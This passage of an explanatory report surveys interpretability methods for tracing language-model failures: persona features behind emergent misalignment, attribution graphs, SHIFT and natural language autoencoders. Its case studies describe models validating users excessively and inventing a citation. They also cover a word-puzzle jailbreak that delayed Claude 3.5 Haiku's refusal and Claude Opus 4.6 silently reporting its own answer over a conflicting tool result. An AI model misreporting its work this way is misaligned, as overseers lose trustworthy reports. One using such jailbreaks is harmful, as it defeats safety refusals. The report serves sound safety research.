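Wang and colleagues point out that this was an easy case. They already knew what the misbehaviour was, they could reproduce and grade it easily, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow. A normal training run changes many things at once, so the features that cause a particular failure may be far down the list.

When the researchers repeated the ranking using only the fine-tuning examples, as if they didn't know what had gone wrong, the toxic persona feature dropped from 10th to 58th. The three main sarcasm features also stayed in the top 100, but two of the original ten features fell out of the top 1,000. An investigator could still have found the most important features this way, but would have had to pick them out by their labels from among dozens of irrelevant features.

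The original search also ignored features whose activity had fallen. In a follow-up, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, Dupre la Tour examined the 1,000 that fell most. Several relate to answering questions and giving practical advice. The one that fell furthest is normally most active where the assistant's reply begins. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1 percent in every misaligned model and kept the answers coherent. Subtracting features like these from the original model often caused little misalignment. Dupre la Tour concludes that they protect against misalignment, whereas the toxic persona drives it. An investigator who looks for causes of failure by steering only the original model would miss most of these protective features.

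Outside researchers have reproduced the main result. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, ran a similar comparison on four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They compared each misaligned model with one trained on good advice in the same field, rather than with the original model, so that changes caused only by training on medical or legal text would cancel out. They found the same kinds of feature. Those for jailbreak characters, sarcasm and manipulation became more active, while those for refusal and the assistant's identity became less active. In the largest model, one feature alone induced a misalignment rate of 62 percent, compared with 35 percent from fine-tuning.

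Vetter and colleagues selected 126 features with suspicious or relevant labels from those that had changed most, but only 25 of them induced misalignment when steered. The size of a feature's change did not predict how well it would steer. Selecting by label did help, since the selected features produced an average misalignment rate of 2 to 5 percent, against at most 0.2 percent for features picked at random from the same pool of large changes. Activation differences are therefore useful for making a long list of candidates, but someone still has to read the labels and run the interventions.

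This kind of comparison can also miss features that fine-tuning creates. Wang and colleagues trained their SAE on the model before fine-tuning, so they could see old features getting stronger or weaker but not new ones. Barez and colleagues describe two alternatives. One is to keep training the SAE in stages, on different combinations of the old and new models and data. If a feature appears only when the new model processes the new data, fine-tuning probably introduced it. The other is a *crosscoder*, a network that learns one dictionary of features for both models. It stores a separate vector for each feature in each model. If a feature's vector is long in one model and very short in the other, the feature probably exists only in the first.

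Crosscoders tend to miss features that only one model has, because their training rewards features that help to reconstruct both models, according to *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026). *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) adds that existing versions are not sensitive enough to detect the subtle changes that narrow fine-tuning makes. Crosscoders can also report differences that don't exist. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a toy model in which researchers knew which features the two sides shared. An apparent difference between shared and exclusive features appeared with a small dictionary but disappeared when the dictionary was larger and there were fewer features to learn.

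In emergent misalignment, at least, the misaligned answers seem to come mostly from features the model had before fine-tuning. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) took an open 14-billion-parameter model that had not yet been fine-tuned on anything harmful and had it read identical replies, described in one case as coming from a reckless speaker and in the other from a careful one. Nadaf derived a small set of directions from the differences in the model's activations. Removing these directions throughout a later fine-tuning run on bad data reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing the same number of random directions made no difference. However, the model also failed to learn the narrow bad behaviour, which makes the result less impressive, since a model that learns nothing from the bad examples has nothing to generalise.

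### Estimating each feature's effect

Comparing activations requires a second, closely related model and ranks features by how much they changed rather than by how they affect the output. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) avoid both problems in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*. They use one model and estimate how much less likely a bad completion would have been if a given feature had been at its average level.

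They start with the loss *L*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the completion. A higher loss means a less likely completion. Let *x* be the projection of the activation onto the feature at one token of the prompt, and let *m* be the average projection over many other prompts. Setting the feature to its average changes the loss by

ΔL = L(m) − L(x)

Computing this exactly requires a new run of the model for every feature. The estimate uses the gradient *g* instead, which is the slope of the loss along the feature's direction at the current activation. If the slope stays the same all the way from *x* to *m*, the change in the loss is the slope times the distance:

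ΔL ≈ g × (m − x) = −g × (x − m)

Take the projection of 4.4 from the earlier two-number example, and suppose the feature's average is 0.4 and the gradient is −0.5. Then

ΔL ≈ −(−0.5) × (4.4 − 0.4) = 0.5 × 4.0 = 2.0

The loss would rise by 2, making the bad completion about 7.4 times less likely (*e*² ≈ 7.4), which means the feature was supporting that completion.

This takes little compute because one backward pass gives the gradient for the whole activation at every token. Getting the slope along a particular feature then requires only a projection, which the computer can repeat 2 million times without running the model again.

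A feature with the same gradient of −0.5 but a projection of 0.4, exactly its average, scores zero. Strengthening the feature might well produce the bad completion, but it can't explain a completion that appeared while the feature was at its usual level. Ranking features by the gradient alone would find the ones that could cause the failure. To find the ones that did, attribution also uses the difference between each feature's projection and its average. For the same reason, Dupre la Tour and Mossing recommend using completions that the model itself wrote.

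To discount features that support any sensible reply, they compare a bad and a good completion of the same prompt, using whole answers instead of single tokens. For each feature, they subtract its score for the good completion from its score for the bad one. The prompt's activations are the same for both, so only the gradients differ. If the gradient in the example were −0.4 for the good completion, the feature's score there would be 1.6, only 0.4 lower than for the bad one. The feature would then support both answers, but the bad one slightly more. Averaging these differences over all the tokens in a prompt and over many pairs reduces the noise.

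They tested this on two failures. The first was emergent misalignment in a model fine-tuned on inaccurate health information, for which they collected 35 pairs of aligned and misaligned completions. The second was a model sometimes validating a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have, for which they collected 148 pairs. In each case, they compared the 100 features with the largest difference in attribution with the 100 whose activations differed most between the failing model and a well-behaved one. They then steered with every feature on both lists and graded the new completions.

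Attribution gave the better list for both failures. It contained more features that could steer the failing model towards good behaviour or the well-behaved model towards bad behaviour, and the average effect was larger. This is roughly what one would expect, because attribution estimates an effect on the output and the activation difference doesn't. The comparison covers only two failures. Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect the advantage to grow after broader fine-tuning, where many more features change for unrelated reasons. The method needs prompts to which the model sometimes responds well and sometimes badly, so a model that fails every time provides no natural pairs.

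The same feature ranked first in both studies. In ordinary text, it is most active on heated political argument, and steering with it makes a model's answers aggressive and extreme, so the researchers named it the "provocative" feature. Steering with it also increased misalignment by 53 percent and undesirable validation by 40 percent, more than any other feature on either list.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing don't say whether these are percentage points, but they probably are. They measured the first increase on a model with no misaligned behaviour, and a relative increase from zero would be meaningless. Wang and colleagues, whose grading rubric they reused, plot their steering results as absolute changes.

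Surprisingly, one feature can produce both open malice and excessive agreement with a user. The two failures may share a cause. But the feature might just make a model more extreme in whatever it says, which a grader could count as malice on one set of prompts and as excessive validation on the other. Steering with the feature on prompts where neither failure is likely, and grading the answers for tone, would help distinguish these explanations.

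### Why the estimate needs a separate test

The formula assumes that the slope stays about the same between the feature's current level and its average, so it fails badly if the output has levelled off. Suppose the output follows an S-shaped curve, the sigmoid 1/(1 + *e*^−x), and the feature currently puts *x* at 6. The output is then 0.998, and the slope is only about 0.0025. If removing the feature takes *x* to 0, the formula estimates that the output will fall by 6 × 0.0025, or 0.015. The output actually falls from 0.998 to 0.5, more than 30 times as much. The feature would therefore get a score close to zero, even though removing it halves the output. Averaging the slope over several points between the two levels gives a better estimate but takes more computation.

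How often this matters depends on the model and the size of the change. Guo and colleagues compared estimates with real interventions in four older open models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-8B. When they removed single features that had an effect, the gradient estimate got its direction right 91 to 97 percent of the time, while predictions from probes got it right only 17 to 35 percent of the time. The comparison is a little unfair to the probes because they used only the last token of the prompt, so they often predicted no effect for features that were active earlier, which counted as misses. The gradient estimate also held up fairly well when the researchers raised a feature up to its highest natural level. At five times that level, the error was more than half the size of the estimate for most features.

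Gradient estimates were much less accurate for π0.5, a robot-control model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared them with the measured effects of activation patching and found a correlation of 0.089, indistinguishable from zero. For altered instructions about directions, the estimate predicted the largest positive effect of all, but the measured effect was negative.

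Researchers usually test a high-scoring feature by steering, which means running the model with changed activations. The result therefore doesn't rely on a linear approximation. Steering also lets the model write new completions, which are what people care about and might be bad in some other way. The attribution score only concerns the probability of completions the model has already written.

Steering can also mislead. OpenAI's researchers call it a "blunt instrument" because a push strong enough to cause misalignment sometimes makes the answers incoherent or cuts them off. Wang and colleagues therefore limited incoherence to 10 percent, and a comparison with random features is important for the same reason. Vetter and colleagues found that, in two of their four models, the features that best induced misalignment did not consistently correct it in the fine-tuned versions. Those features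 can cause the failure, but something else may have caused it in the model under investigation.

For debugging, the more relevant test is to weaken the suspected feature in the failing model and see whether the failure goes away while the model's other answers stay normal. The toxic persona feature passed this test in some of the misaligned models and only partly in others. Even where it passed, the result doesn't explain how a question about making money activated the feature.

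## Tracing the steps that led to the failure

Circuit analysis tries to trace which components influenced which, and in what order, from the words of the prompt to the output token. The aim is to explain what activated the suspect features and what effects they had, which a short list of those features doesn't show.

The order of the steps matters when repairing a failure. Suppose two features are active before a wrong answer, and removing either one makes the answer less likely. If the first feature activates the second, there may be only one fault to find, at the first feature or before it, but there may be two if the features act separately.

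### Building an attribution graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes an Anthropic method that produces an attribution graph for one prompt and one output token. Several other groups have since reimplemented it. The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. In the paper's introductory example, Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The question is whether Haiku first worked out that the state was Texas or had memorised the answer.

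The first step is to replace the MLP blocks, the parts of the model that are hardest to interpret. An SAE describes an activation at one point in the network, but not how an MLP block turned its input into its output. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a *cross-layer transcoder*, which predicts the MLP blocks' outputs using a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones. The largest dictionary for Haiku has 30 million features. Replacing the MLP blocks with the transcoder gives a *replacement model*.

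The replacement model only approximates the original. For a small 18-layer research model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original about half the time. The test excluded easy tokens by using only those that the original predicted correctly but without great confidence.

The researchers then correct the copy for the prompt under investigation. At each token and layer, they calculate the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's prediction, and add it back as an *error node*. They also reuse the original run's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. The corrected copy produces exactly the same output as the original. The error nodes guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two work in the same way.

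With these parts fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum, and the edges of the graph are its terms. An edge is the activation of the source feature multiplied by the strength of its connection to the target. Here is an invented example for a "Texas" feature with three inputs:

"Dallas" feature: 3 × 0.5 = 1.5

"California" feature: 2 × (−0.4) = −0.8

error node: 0.6

total: 1.5 − 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.3

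"Dallas" activates the feature and "California" inhibits it. The error node has no inputs, so an investigator can't trace that 0.6 further back.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so software prunes the graph. It first calculates each input's share of a node by dividing the input's absolute size by the sum of the absolute sizes of all the node's inputs. In the example, the sum is 1.5 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 2.9, and the share of "Dallas" is 1.5 / 2.9, or about 0.52. If "Texas" has a share of 0.4 in the output, the path from "Dallas" through "Texas" has a strength of 0.52 × 0.4, or about 0.21. A node's influence is the sum of the strengths of all its paths to the output, and the software drops the nodes with little influence.

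With the default settings, pruning removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour the graph explains by about a fifth. How much to prune is a judgement call. For one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues show graphs with 236, 55 and 27 nodes, which have completeness scores of 0.87, 0.70 and 0.58.

People then group features that play the same role. One of the Texas features in the Dallas graph responds to Texan law and government. Those topics are irrelevant to the question, but the feature still carries the information that the state is Texas, so the researchers put it in a "Texas" group with the others. They tried to automate the grouping but found no method good enough. *ADAG* (2026) automates both the grouping and the descriptions. Its graphs use the model's own MLP neurons instead of transcoder features, and it finds the important neurons with a form of relevance propagation,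 the family of methods Tan and colleagues used to score prompt tokens.

The graph describes the copy, so it is still a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues changed features in the original and measured the result. Suppressing the "Dallas" group weakened the "Texas" group but hardly affected the features for naming a capital. Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, changed the answer to "Sacramento". They had chosen the labels and groups before running these tests, so they couldn't adjust them to fit the results. Haiku therefore did use Texas as an intermediate step. The graph also contains a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so Haiku probably used a memorised shortcut as well.

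Some checks of this kind can't fail, because the intervention method holds activations at their altered values over a range of layers, and any direct effect inside that range is bound to agree with the graph. The effect on the model's output isn't guaranteed to agree, and Lindsey and colleagues treat it as the most important evidence.

### Why the model invented an answer

A language model learns to continue text plausibly, so it will readily make up a fact if nothing stops it. Later training teaches a chat assistant to decline to answer when it lacks the information. Lindsey and colleagues looked for the mechanism behind this behavior in Haiku, then examined what happens when it fails.

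When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku apologised and said it had no record of such a person. In the graph, the apology came from a group of "can't answer" features. Features active in any conversation with the assistant activate this group directly, so Haiku declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen it further. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers inhibited the "can't answer" group, and Haiku replied "Basketball". Strengthening the "known answer" features on the Batkin question made Haiku name a sport more or less at random, sometimes chess.

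They investigated a false citation. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. When asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-authored the study, it declined to answer. The graphs suggest that Haiku treated a familiar name as a sign that it could answer. Karpathy's name activated several of the "known answer" features, though more weakly than Jordan's had. These inhibited the "can't answer" features, which are on by default, and Haiku then made a plausible guess.

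Lindsey and colleagues tested this by suppressing the "known answer" features on the Karpathy question. The "can't answer" features became more active, and Haiku eventually declined to answer. This intervention produced the behaviour developers want, unlike the ablation in Venkatesh's counting study.

Suppressing these features would not necessarily be a good repair. On the Jordan question, where Haiku did know the answer, suppressing them sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" instead of "Basketball". The features seem to control whether Haiku answers at all. A useful follow-up would compare the features' activity on many questions about famous people, some of which Haiku can answer and some of which it can't. If the activity is the same for both, the model has no separate signal in these features for whether it knows the fact, and training would have to create one.

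The circuit is also incomplete. On the Jordan question, activating the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make Haiku decline to answer. More generally, Lindsey and colleagues had to push features well beyond their normal levels to get interesting effects, which they take as a sign that they found only part of the mechanism.

This failure occurred because the "can't answer" features were not active enough. A single attribution graph would not have revealed this, because attribution graphs show only active features. The researchers knew to look for the "can't answer" features because they had compared questions about known and unknown people. This comparison works like a contrast pair, but with two prompts instead of two output tokens.

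### Why the refusal came late

The second failure was a jailbreak. A user asked how to make a weapon but hid the weapon's name in a word puzzle. Haiku solved the puzzle, began giving instructions, and refused only after finishing its first sentence.

Lindsey and colleagues first traced a normal refusal for comparison. When the request names the weapon openly, features for the weapon combine with features for the word "make" to activate features for making that weapon. The combined features activate more general features for harmful requests, which produce the refusal.

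The graph suggests that Haiku failed to refuse because it hadn't identified the hidden word, rather than because the prompt overrode a refusal. Haiku solved the puzzle in separate pieces, each of which raised the score of the right output, and never combined the pieces into a representation of the whole word. The refusal mechanism therefore had nothing to respond to until Haiku had written the word down.

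This doesn't explain why Haiku kept going after it had written the word. Features for the weapon were active by then, but features for harmful requests were weak. The researchers suspected that Haiku didn't connect the weapon with the request for instructions until it restated the request in its answer. To test this, they activated a feature for making the weapon at the moment the word appeared. The harmful-request features became active, and Haiku could then refuse immediately. Strengthening features for the word in general never raised the chance of a refusal above 6 percent. So Haiku had probably not yet combined the weapon with the request when it wrote the word.

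By the time Haiku had restated the request, the features representing making the weapon were nearly as active as when the request was undisguised. But Haiku had already begun a sentence, and its chance of refusing at that point was only about 5 percent. Once it had started listing ingredients, grammar and consistency strongly favoured completing the list. It refused at the start of the next sentence, with the word "However".

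The graph doesn't show how attention patterns contribute to this last step, because the method takes them as given. When Lindsey and colleagues switched off the features that mark a new sentence but held attention patterns fixed, Haiku still refused, only without the "However". When they also let the attention patterns change, Haiku kept complying, so attention plays a large part in the refusal.

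The case suggests two defenses. Developers could add a filter that checks the answer as the model writes it, which would have detected the dangerous word almost immediately, even though the prompt contained no such words for a filter to find. They could also train the model on examples of answers that break off early, since Haiku needed to be able to stop in the middle of a sentence. One graph is not enough to be certain of either idea, but both are easy to test on other jailbreaks, and researchers have since compared the graphs of jailbroken and clean prompts.

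### Removing a shortcut from a classifier

Both of those cases concern a single answer. Other failures recur across thousands of answers, and for these it makes more sense to look for a circuit that operates over a whole dataset. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) builds such circuits from SAE features and uses them to repair a classifier that learned the wrong thing.

Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell from a short biography whether someone was a professor or a nurse. They deliberately chose biased training data in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, which made gender a spurious cue. A classifier that used only gender would be right every time on this data, but only half the time on a test set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

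Their repair procedure, called SHIFT, goes like this:

1. Estimate how much each SAE feature contributes to the classifier's accuracy on the biased data, using gradients averaged over several points.
2. Have a person inspect the most influential features and judge whether each one is relevant to the task. A feature for nursing qualifications would be relevant, and one for female pronouns would not.
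3. Remove the irrelevant features by setting them to zero.
4. If desired, train the classifier further on the same biased data with those features still removed.

After this treatment, the classifier performed as well on the balanced data as one trained on balanced data from the start, according to the project page for *Sparse Feature Circuits*. This is impressive because SHIFT never uses a counterexample such as a male nurse. The biased data can't show which cue is the right one, so the person reading the features has to supply that information.

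The post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* argues that the test was too easy, because SAEs could do well on Bias in Bios (the dataset of biographies) even if they found only features for particular words. Words such as "she" and "his" reveal gender very reliably, and a person can easily spot features for them. A subtler cue, such as a tone of writing that happens to go with one profession, might be spread over many features with vague labels. The post says that this is a criticism of the dataset and doesn't show that SHIFT is a bad method.

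Researchers have since turned SHIFT into a standard test of SAEs. In the version used by *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a probe trained to predict the spurious cue replaces the human judge, and the features that contribute most to the probe are the ones to remove. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the removal achieves:

score = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy with balanced training − accuracy before)

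If a classifier started at 60 percent, reached 84 percent after the removal, and would have reached 90 percent with balanced training, the score would be 24 / 30, or 0.8. Automating the judgement lets researchers compare many SAEs, but the probe needs labels for the spurious cue. The automated version therefore loses the most attractive part of the original procedure, which was its ability to find cues that nobody had thought of.

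In a later, harder case, Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, removed SAE features from Gemma-2-9B, an open 9-billion-parameter model, to reduce stereotypes about which people hold which jobs. They also checked that the model could still recognise the demographic group that a name suggests, because losing this ability would mean the edit had damaged the model. Removing features chosen by attribution reduced race and gender stereotypes about professions while preserving recognition of names. For bias about education, choosing features by correlation worked better, so neither method is always the right one.

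Computation time is another obstacle, because testing every connection between thousands of features takes a great many runs of the model. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by recording activations once and using regression to find which earlier features best predict each later one. The resulting circuits were about as accurate as those from a leading intervention-based method on a benchmark of mostly synthetic models with known circuits, and took much less time to compute. They also performed comparably on a task of the kind SHIFT addresses, where a classifier must handle data unlike its training data. But regression on recorded activations finds statistical dependence, not causation, so an investigator would still need to test the important connections.

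### How much the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for "about a quarter of the prompts we've tried", and the cases in their paper come from that quarter. They write that even in those cases, the findings "only capture a small fraction of the mechanisms of the model". They also warn that the method would quite probably miss a computation that matters for safety, so a graph with nothing alarming in it is only weak evidence that a model is safe.

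Many of the graphs' failures come from attention. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph correctly traced its answer, "B", to a feature for the letter next to the correct option. The graph shows what information the model moved but not why the information came from that position, so it doesn't explain how the model picked out the correct option. Ameisen and colleagues say that in many such cases their graphs are "essentially useless".

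Error nodes cause other tracing failures. Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled spelling, for malicious software. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. Two scores measure how much of a graph is explained by features rather than error nodes. The *completeness score* is the share of input to the important nodes that comes from features. The *replacement score* is stricter and counts only influence that runs from the prompt to the output entirely through features. A representative graph for the 18-layer model scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement.

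A graph also describes only one run of the model. A joint review by researchers from five organisations, introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, compares graphs to "execution traces". A graph can show how a model added 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. To learn whether a failure is systematic, an investigator has to trace several similar prompts and see which steps recur.

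Outside researchers can use the method on models of moderate size. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library and a website where anyone can make a graph without programming. The paper on the library, *circuit-tracer* by Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), tests models with up to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion for earlier open tools. The library needs a set of transcoders for each model, which take a lot of compute to train. It can build a graph for the difference between two logits, so an investigator who already has a contrast pair can trace the exact preference that caused the error.

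Only the developer of a closed model can trace it. Anthropic's researchers, for example, looked inside Claude Opus 4.6 after it ignored a tool's result. Tracing also takes time, which limits how many failures anyone can examine. Lindsey and colleagues say that when the method works, a trained person can spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and get the overall picture in an hour or two, but checking it can take longer.

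### Whether the graphs are reliable

The clearest graphs may not be the most accurate. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports an experiment on a toy model whose logic the researchers knew. The transcoder replaced a calculation with several steps with a sum of single steps that gave the same output. Training rewards a transcoder for using fewer features, and skipping steps is one way to do that. This is a serious worry for debugging because the investigator wants to know the order of the steps. Ameisen and colleagues had noticed something similar in a real model. On one prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders for each layer. Building the graph both ways would reveal such a discrepancy, but not which version is right.

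Ameisen and colleagues also measured how well graphs predict the effects of interventions. The predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. When they altered activations in both the original model and the corrected copy, the two responded similarly one layer later but diverged considerably over further layers. A graph's predictions are therefore more trustworthy for nearby layers than for distant ones.

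*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) examines one reason why predictions go wrong. The paper studies graphs between SAEs at neighbouring layers. These SAEs score every feature, keep a fixed number of the highest-scoring ones and set the rest to zero. A feature just below the cutoff therefore counts as absent, but a small change elsewhere can bring it in at nearly full strength. The usual graph holds the set of selected features fixed, so it leaves out such changes.

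Suppose an SAE keeps the top two features, and an intervention lowers the score of feature B by 0.2:

| Feature | Score before | Score after | True value after | Value the graph predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| B | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0 | 2.8 |
| C | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 0 |

B has dropped out and C has taken its place. The graph predicted a slight weakening of B and missed the exchange entirely.

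Such exchanges are common. Li used five public pairs of SAEs for very small Pythia models (70 and 160 million parameters). Removing one feature changed the selection at the next layer in 74 to 89 percent of cases. Li measured the error of a prediction relative to the size of the true change, so predicting no change would score 1. On the main pair, the usual graph had a median error of 0.739. Li's alternative, the *margin graph*, applies the predicted changes to all the scores and then selects the top features again. Its median error was 0.121. Li also proved that the margin graph is exact if the part of the network between the two SAEs responds linearly to the intervention.

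In Li's one test of how well the graphs explain the model's behaviour, the margin graph did worse than the usual graph. Li put both sets of predicted values back into the model and compared their effects on whether it chose a verb that agreed with its subject. The average error was 0.285 logits for the margin graph, 0.146 for the usual graph, and 0.237 for predicting no change. When C replaces B, the SAE's description of the activation changes a great deal, but the activation may hardly move, because a change in the part the SAE fails to reconstruct cancels most of the difference. So when a feature appears or disappears after an intervention, an investigator may learn more about the SAE than about the model.

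Li's result doesn't directly apply to the graphs of Haiku, because their transcoders keep every feature above a threshold instead of a fixed number of features. Features can still jump at a threshold, but Li did not test a model that uses one. Features don't jump in an SAE that keeps every positive score, and the usual graph's median error was only 0.075 for one such SAE.

The simplest answer to Li's objection is to make the intervention and rerun the model, which gives the exact result. Rerunning was also faster than using the margin graph in most of Li's timings. For 48 interventions on a graphics processor, rerunning the relevant part of the network took about 3 milliseconds, compared with about 10 for the margin graph. Graphs are useful for choosing which interventions to try, but there is little reason to rely on their predictions when an intervention matters. The investigator should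 also judge the result by the model's output, as Lindsey and colleagues did with Haiku.

Another weakness is that rewording a prompt can change which features are active. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) gives the example of a safety auditor who reads features to decide whether to block a request. On the original request, the strongest features concern growing a pathogen. After a slight rewording, they concern workplace culture, and the auditor lets the request through.

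Ladner and Althoff tested SAEs and transcoders on small models from five families, including GPT-2, Gemma and Llama. They compared the 20 strongest features before and after rewording the text. They measured overlap as the number of features that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in at least one. If 15 of the 20 stay the same, the lists contain 25 different features, so the overlap is 15 / 25, or 0.6. Replacing one word with a synonym gave average overlaps between 0.37 and 0.79, depending on the model and the tool, so roughly 11 to 18 of the 20 features remained. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the overlap fell to between 0.13 and 0.54, or roughly 5 to 14 features.

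Some of this comes from GPT-2 itself rather than from the tools. The model changed its predicted next token after 21 percent of the one-word replacements, so its internal state had changed in those cases. Some of the replacements may also have changed the meaning, since a dictionary synonym doesn't fit every context.

Ladner and Althoff used formal verification to separate the tool's errors from the model's. Formal verification proves a limit for every input in a region instead of testing examples. They took a region around each sentence's activations that includes its rewordings, and calculated an upper limit on the gap between the SAE or transcoder and the part of the model it stands in for. They also searched for inputs with a large gap, which gives a lower limit on the largest gap in the region. In GPT-2, both limits rose towards the later layers. The rise in the lower limit shows that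 the tools do get worse there, and that the upper limit isn't rising just because the proof is loose.

Retraining a GPT-2 SAE to keep this gap small reduced the proven limit by about 90 percent. Yet Ladner and Althoff could prove for only two or three of the 20 strongest features that they would survive every rewording. They attribute this mainly to GPT-2's own instability. Each proof also covers only one layer, and it applies to individual features rather than the connections in a graph.

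An investigator can trace several rewordings of the failing prompt and record whether each one still causes the failure. If the failure persists and the same features keep appearing, those features are good candidates for an intervention. If the failure persists but the features change, the explanation probably depends on details of wording that don't affect the failure. If the failure disappears, the features that changed may be a clue to its cause.

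*Certified Circuits* (2026) applies a similar rule to whole datasets by leaving out any component that drops in and out of the circuit when the data change slightly. In a circuit for recognising digital watches, the components it left out responded mostly to hands, wrists and other things that often appear near a watch. The remaining circuit was more accurate and a third smaller. On three language tasks, the stable circuits had 2 to 80 percent fewer connections than ordinary ones and were at least as accurate on unfamiliar prompts.

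## Reading internal states as text and following a failure to its source

An attribution graph explains one output token, which someone has to choose first. Early on, investigators often have no good guess about what went wrong, and an agent's run can contain thousands of tokens that might be worth tracing. Another language model can describe the activations in ordinary sentences, which is one way to get a first guess quickly.

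### How a natural language autoencoder works

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced the *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), which Anthropic now uses for this purpose. An NLA consists of two language models. The *verbaliser* receives one activation from the model under investigation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The *reconstructor* produces an estimate of the activation from those paragraphs alone. If the estimate is close, the text must contain much of the information in the activation.

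Unlike an SAE's features, these descriptions need no labels, and they can mention anything that fits into the space.

The reconstruction error is the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. To put it on a scale, the researchers compare it with the error from always guessing the average activation:

variance explained = 1 − (reconstruction error / error of guessing the average)

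Suppose the real activation is (0.6, 0.8), the rebuilt one is (0.8, 0.6) and the average is (0.2, 0.6). Then

reconstruction error = (−0.2)² + 0.2² = 0.08

error of guessing the average = 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.20

variance explained = 1 − 0.08 / 0.20 = 0.6

A perfect reconstruction would score 1, and guessing the average would score 0. (The real measure averages both errors over many activations before dividing.)

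Training has two stages. The verbaliser and reconstructor start as copies of the model under investigation, which has never been given an activation in place of a word, so the verbaliser writes nonsense at first. For the first stage, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list what a language model would have to be "thinking about" to predict the next words. The verbaliser learned to produce these summaries from the activation at the end of each snippet, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. After this stage, the reconstructions typically explained 30 to 40 percent of the variance in the activations.

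In the second stage, the verbaliser writes its own descriptions, and reinforcement learning rewards it when the reconstructor can accurately rebuild the activation from them. The reconstructor trains on these descriptions at the same time. The finished NLAs explained 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the activations.

This reward doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. The two models could develop a private code, and in early experiments without the first stage, some runs did degenerate into garbled text while their scores improved. To check for a code in the finished NLAs, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words. The first stage probably still affects the descriptions, because Opus 4.5 had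 to imagine another model's thoughts, and the researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

They also tested whether the descriptions are related to what the model does next. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 completes the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". At the end of the first line, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and steered the model with the difference between them. About half the time, the new line ended in "mouse" or "house". Some of these lines were rather odd, so the edit didn't give the model a fully coherent new plan.

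### A tool result the model ignored

Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran automated tests of its behaviour, which showed that it sometimes ignored what a tool returned. In one test, the user told the model to solve a simple arithmetic problem using a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and did not mention the conflict.

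The model may have misread the tool's output, or it may have tried to hide the discrepancy. The answer "491" looks the same in both cases, but a developer would need to respond very differently to each.

The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and went back to this stored answer when it wrote its reply. They also mentioned deception and something being incorrect, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, not at earlier tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore think that the model registered the mismatch but did not plan to deceive.

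They then built an attribution graph, which supported the main part of this account. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was still reading the problem. A feature for numbers ending in 92 was active on the tool's output. Both answers influenced the reply, the earlier one more strongly.

The graph is much weaker evidence about deception. The case against a plan to deceive is that the earlier descriptions don't mention one, but an NLA reads only one layer and leaves out much of the information there. Anyone could test the stored-answer explanation without looking inside the model. If this explanation is right, then on a problem too hard for Opus 4.6 to solve without the tool, the model would have no answer of its own to fall back on and should report the tool's wrong one.

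### Which parts of a description to trust

A word like "deception" in an NLA description calls for caution because NLAs invent details. Even in the rabbit example, the descriptions quoted a sentence that was not in the prompt.

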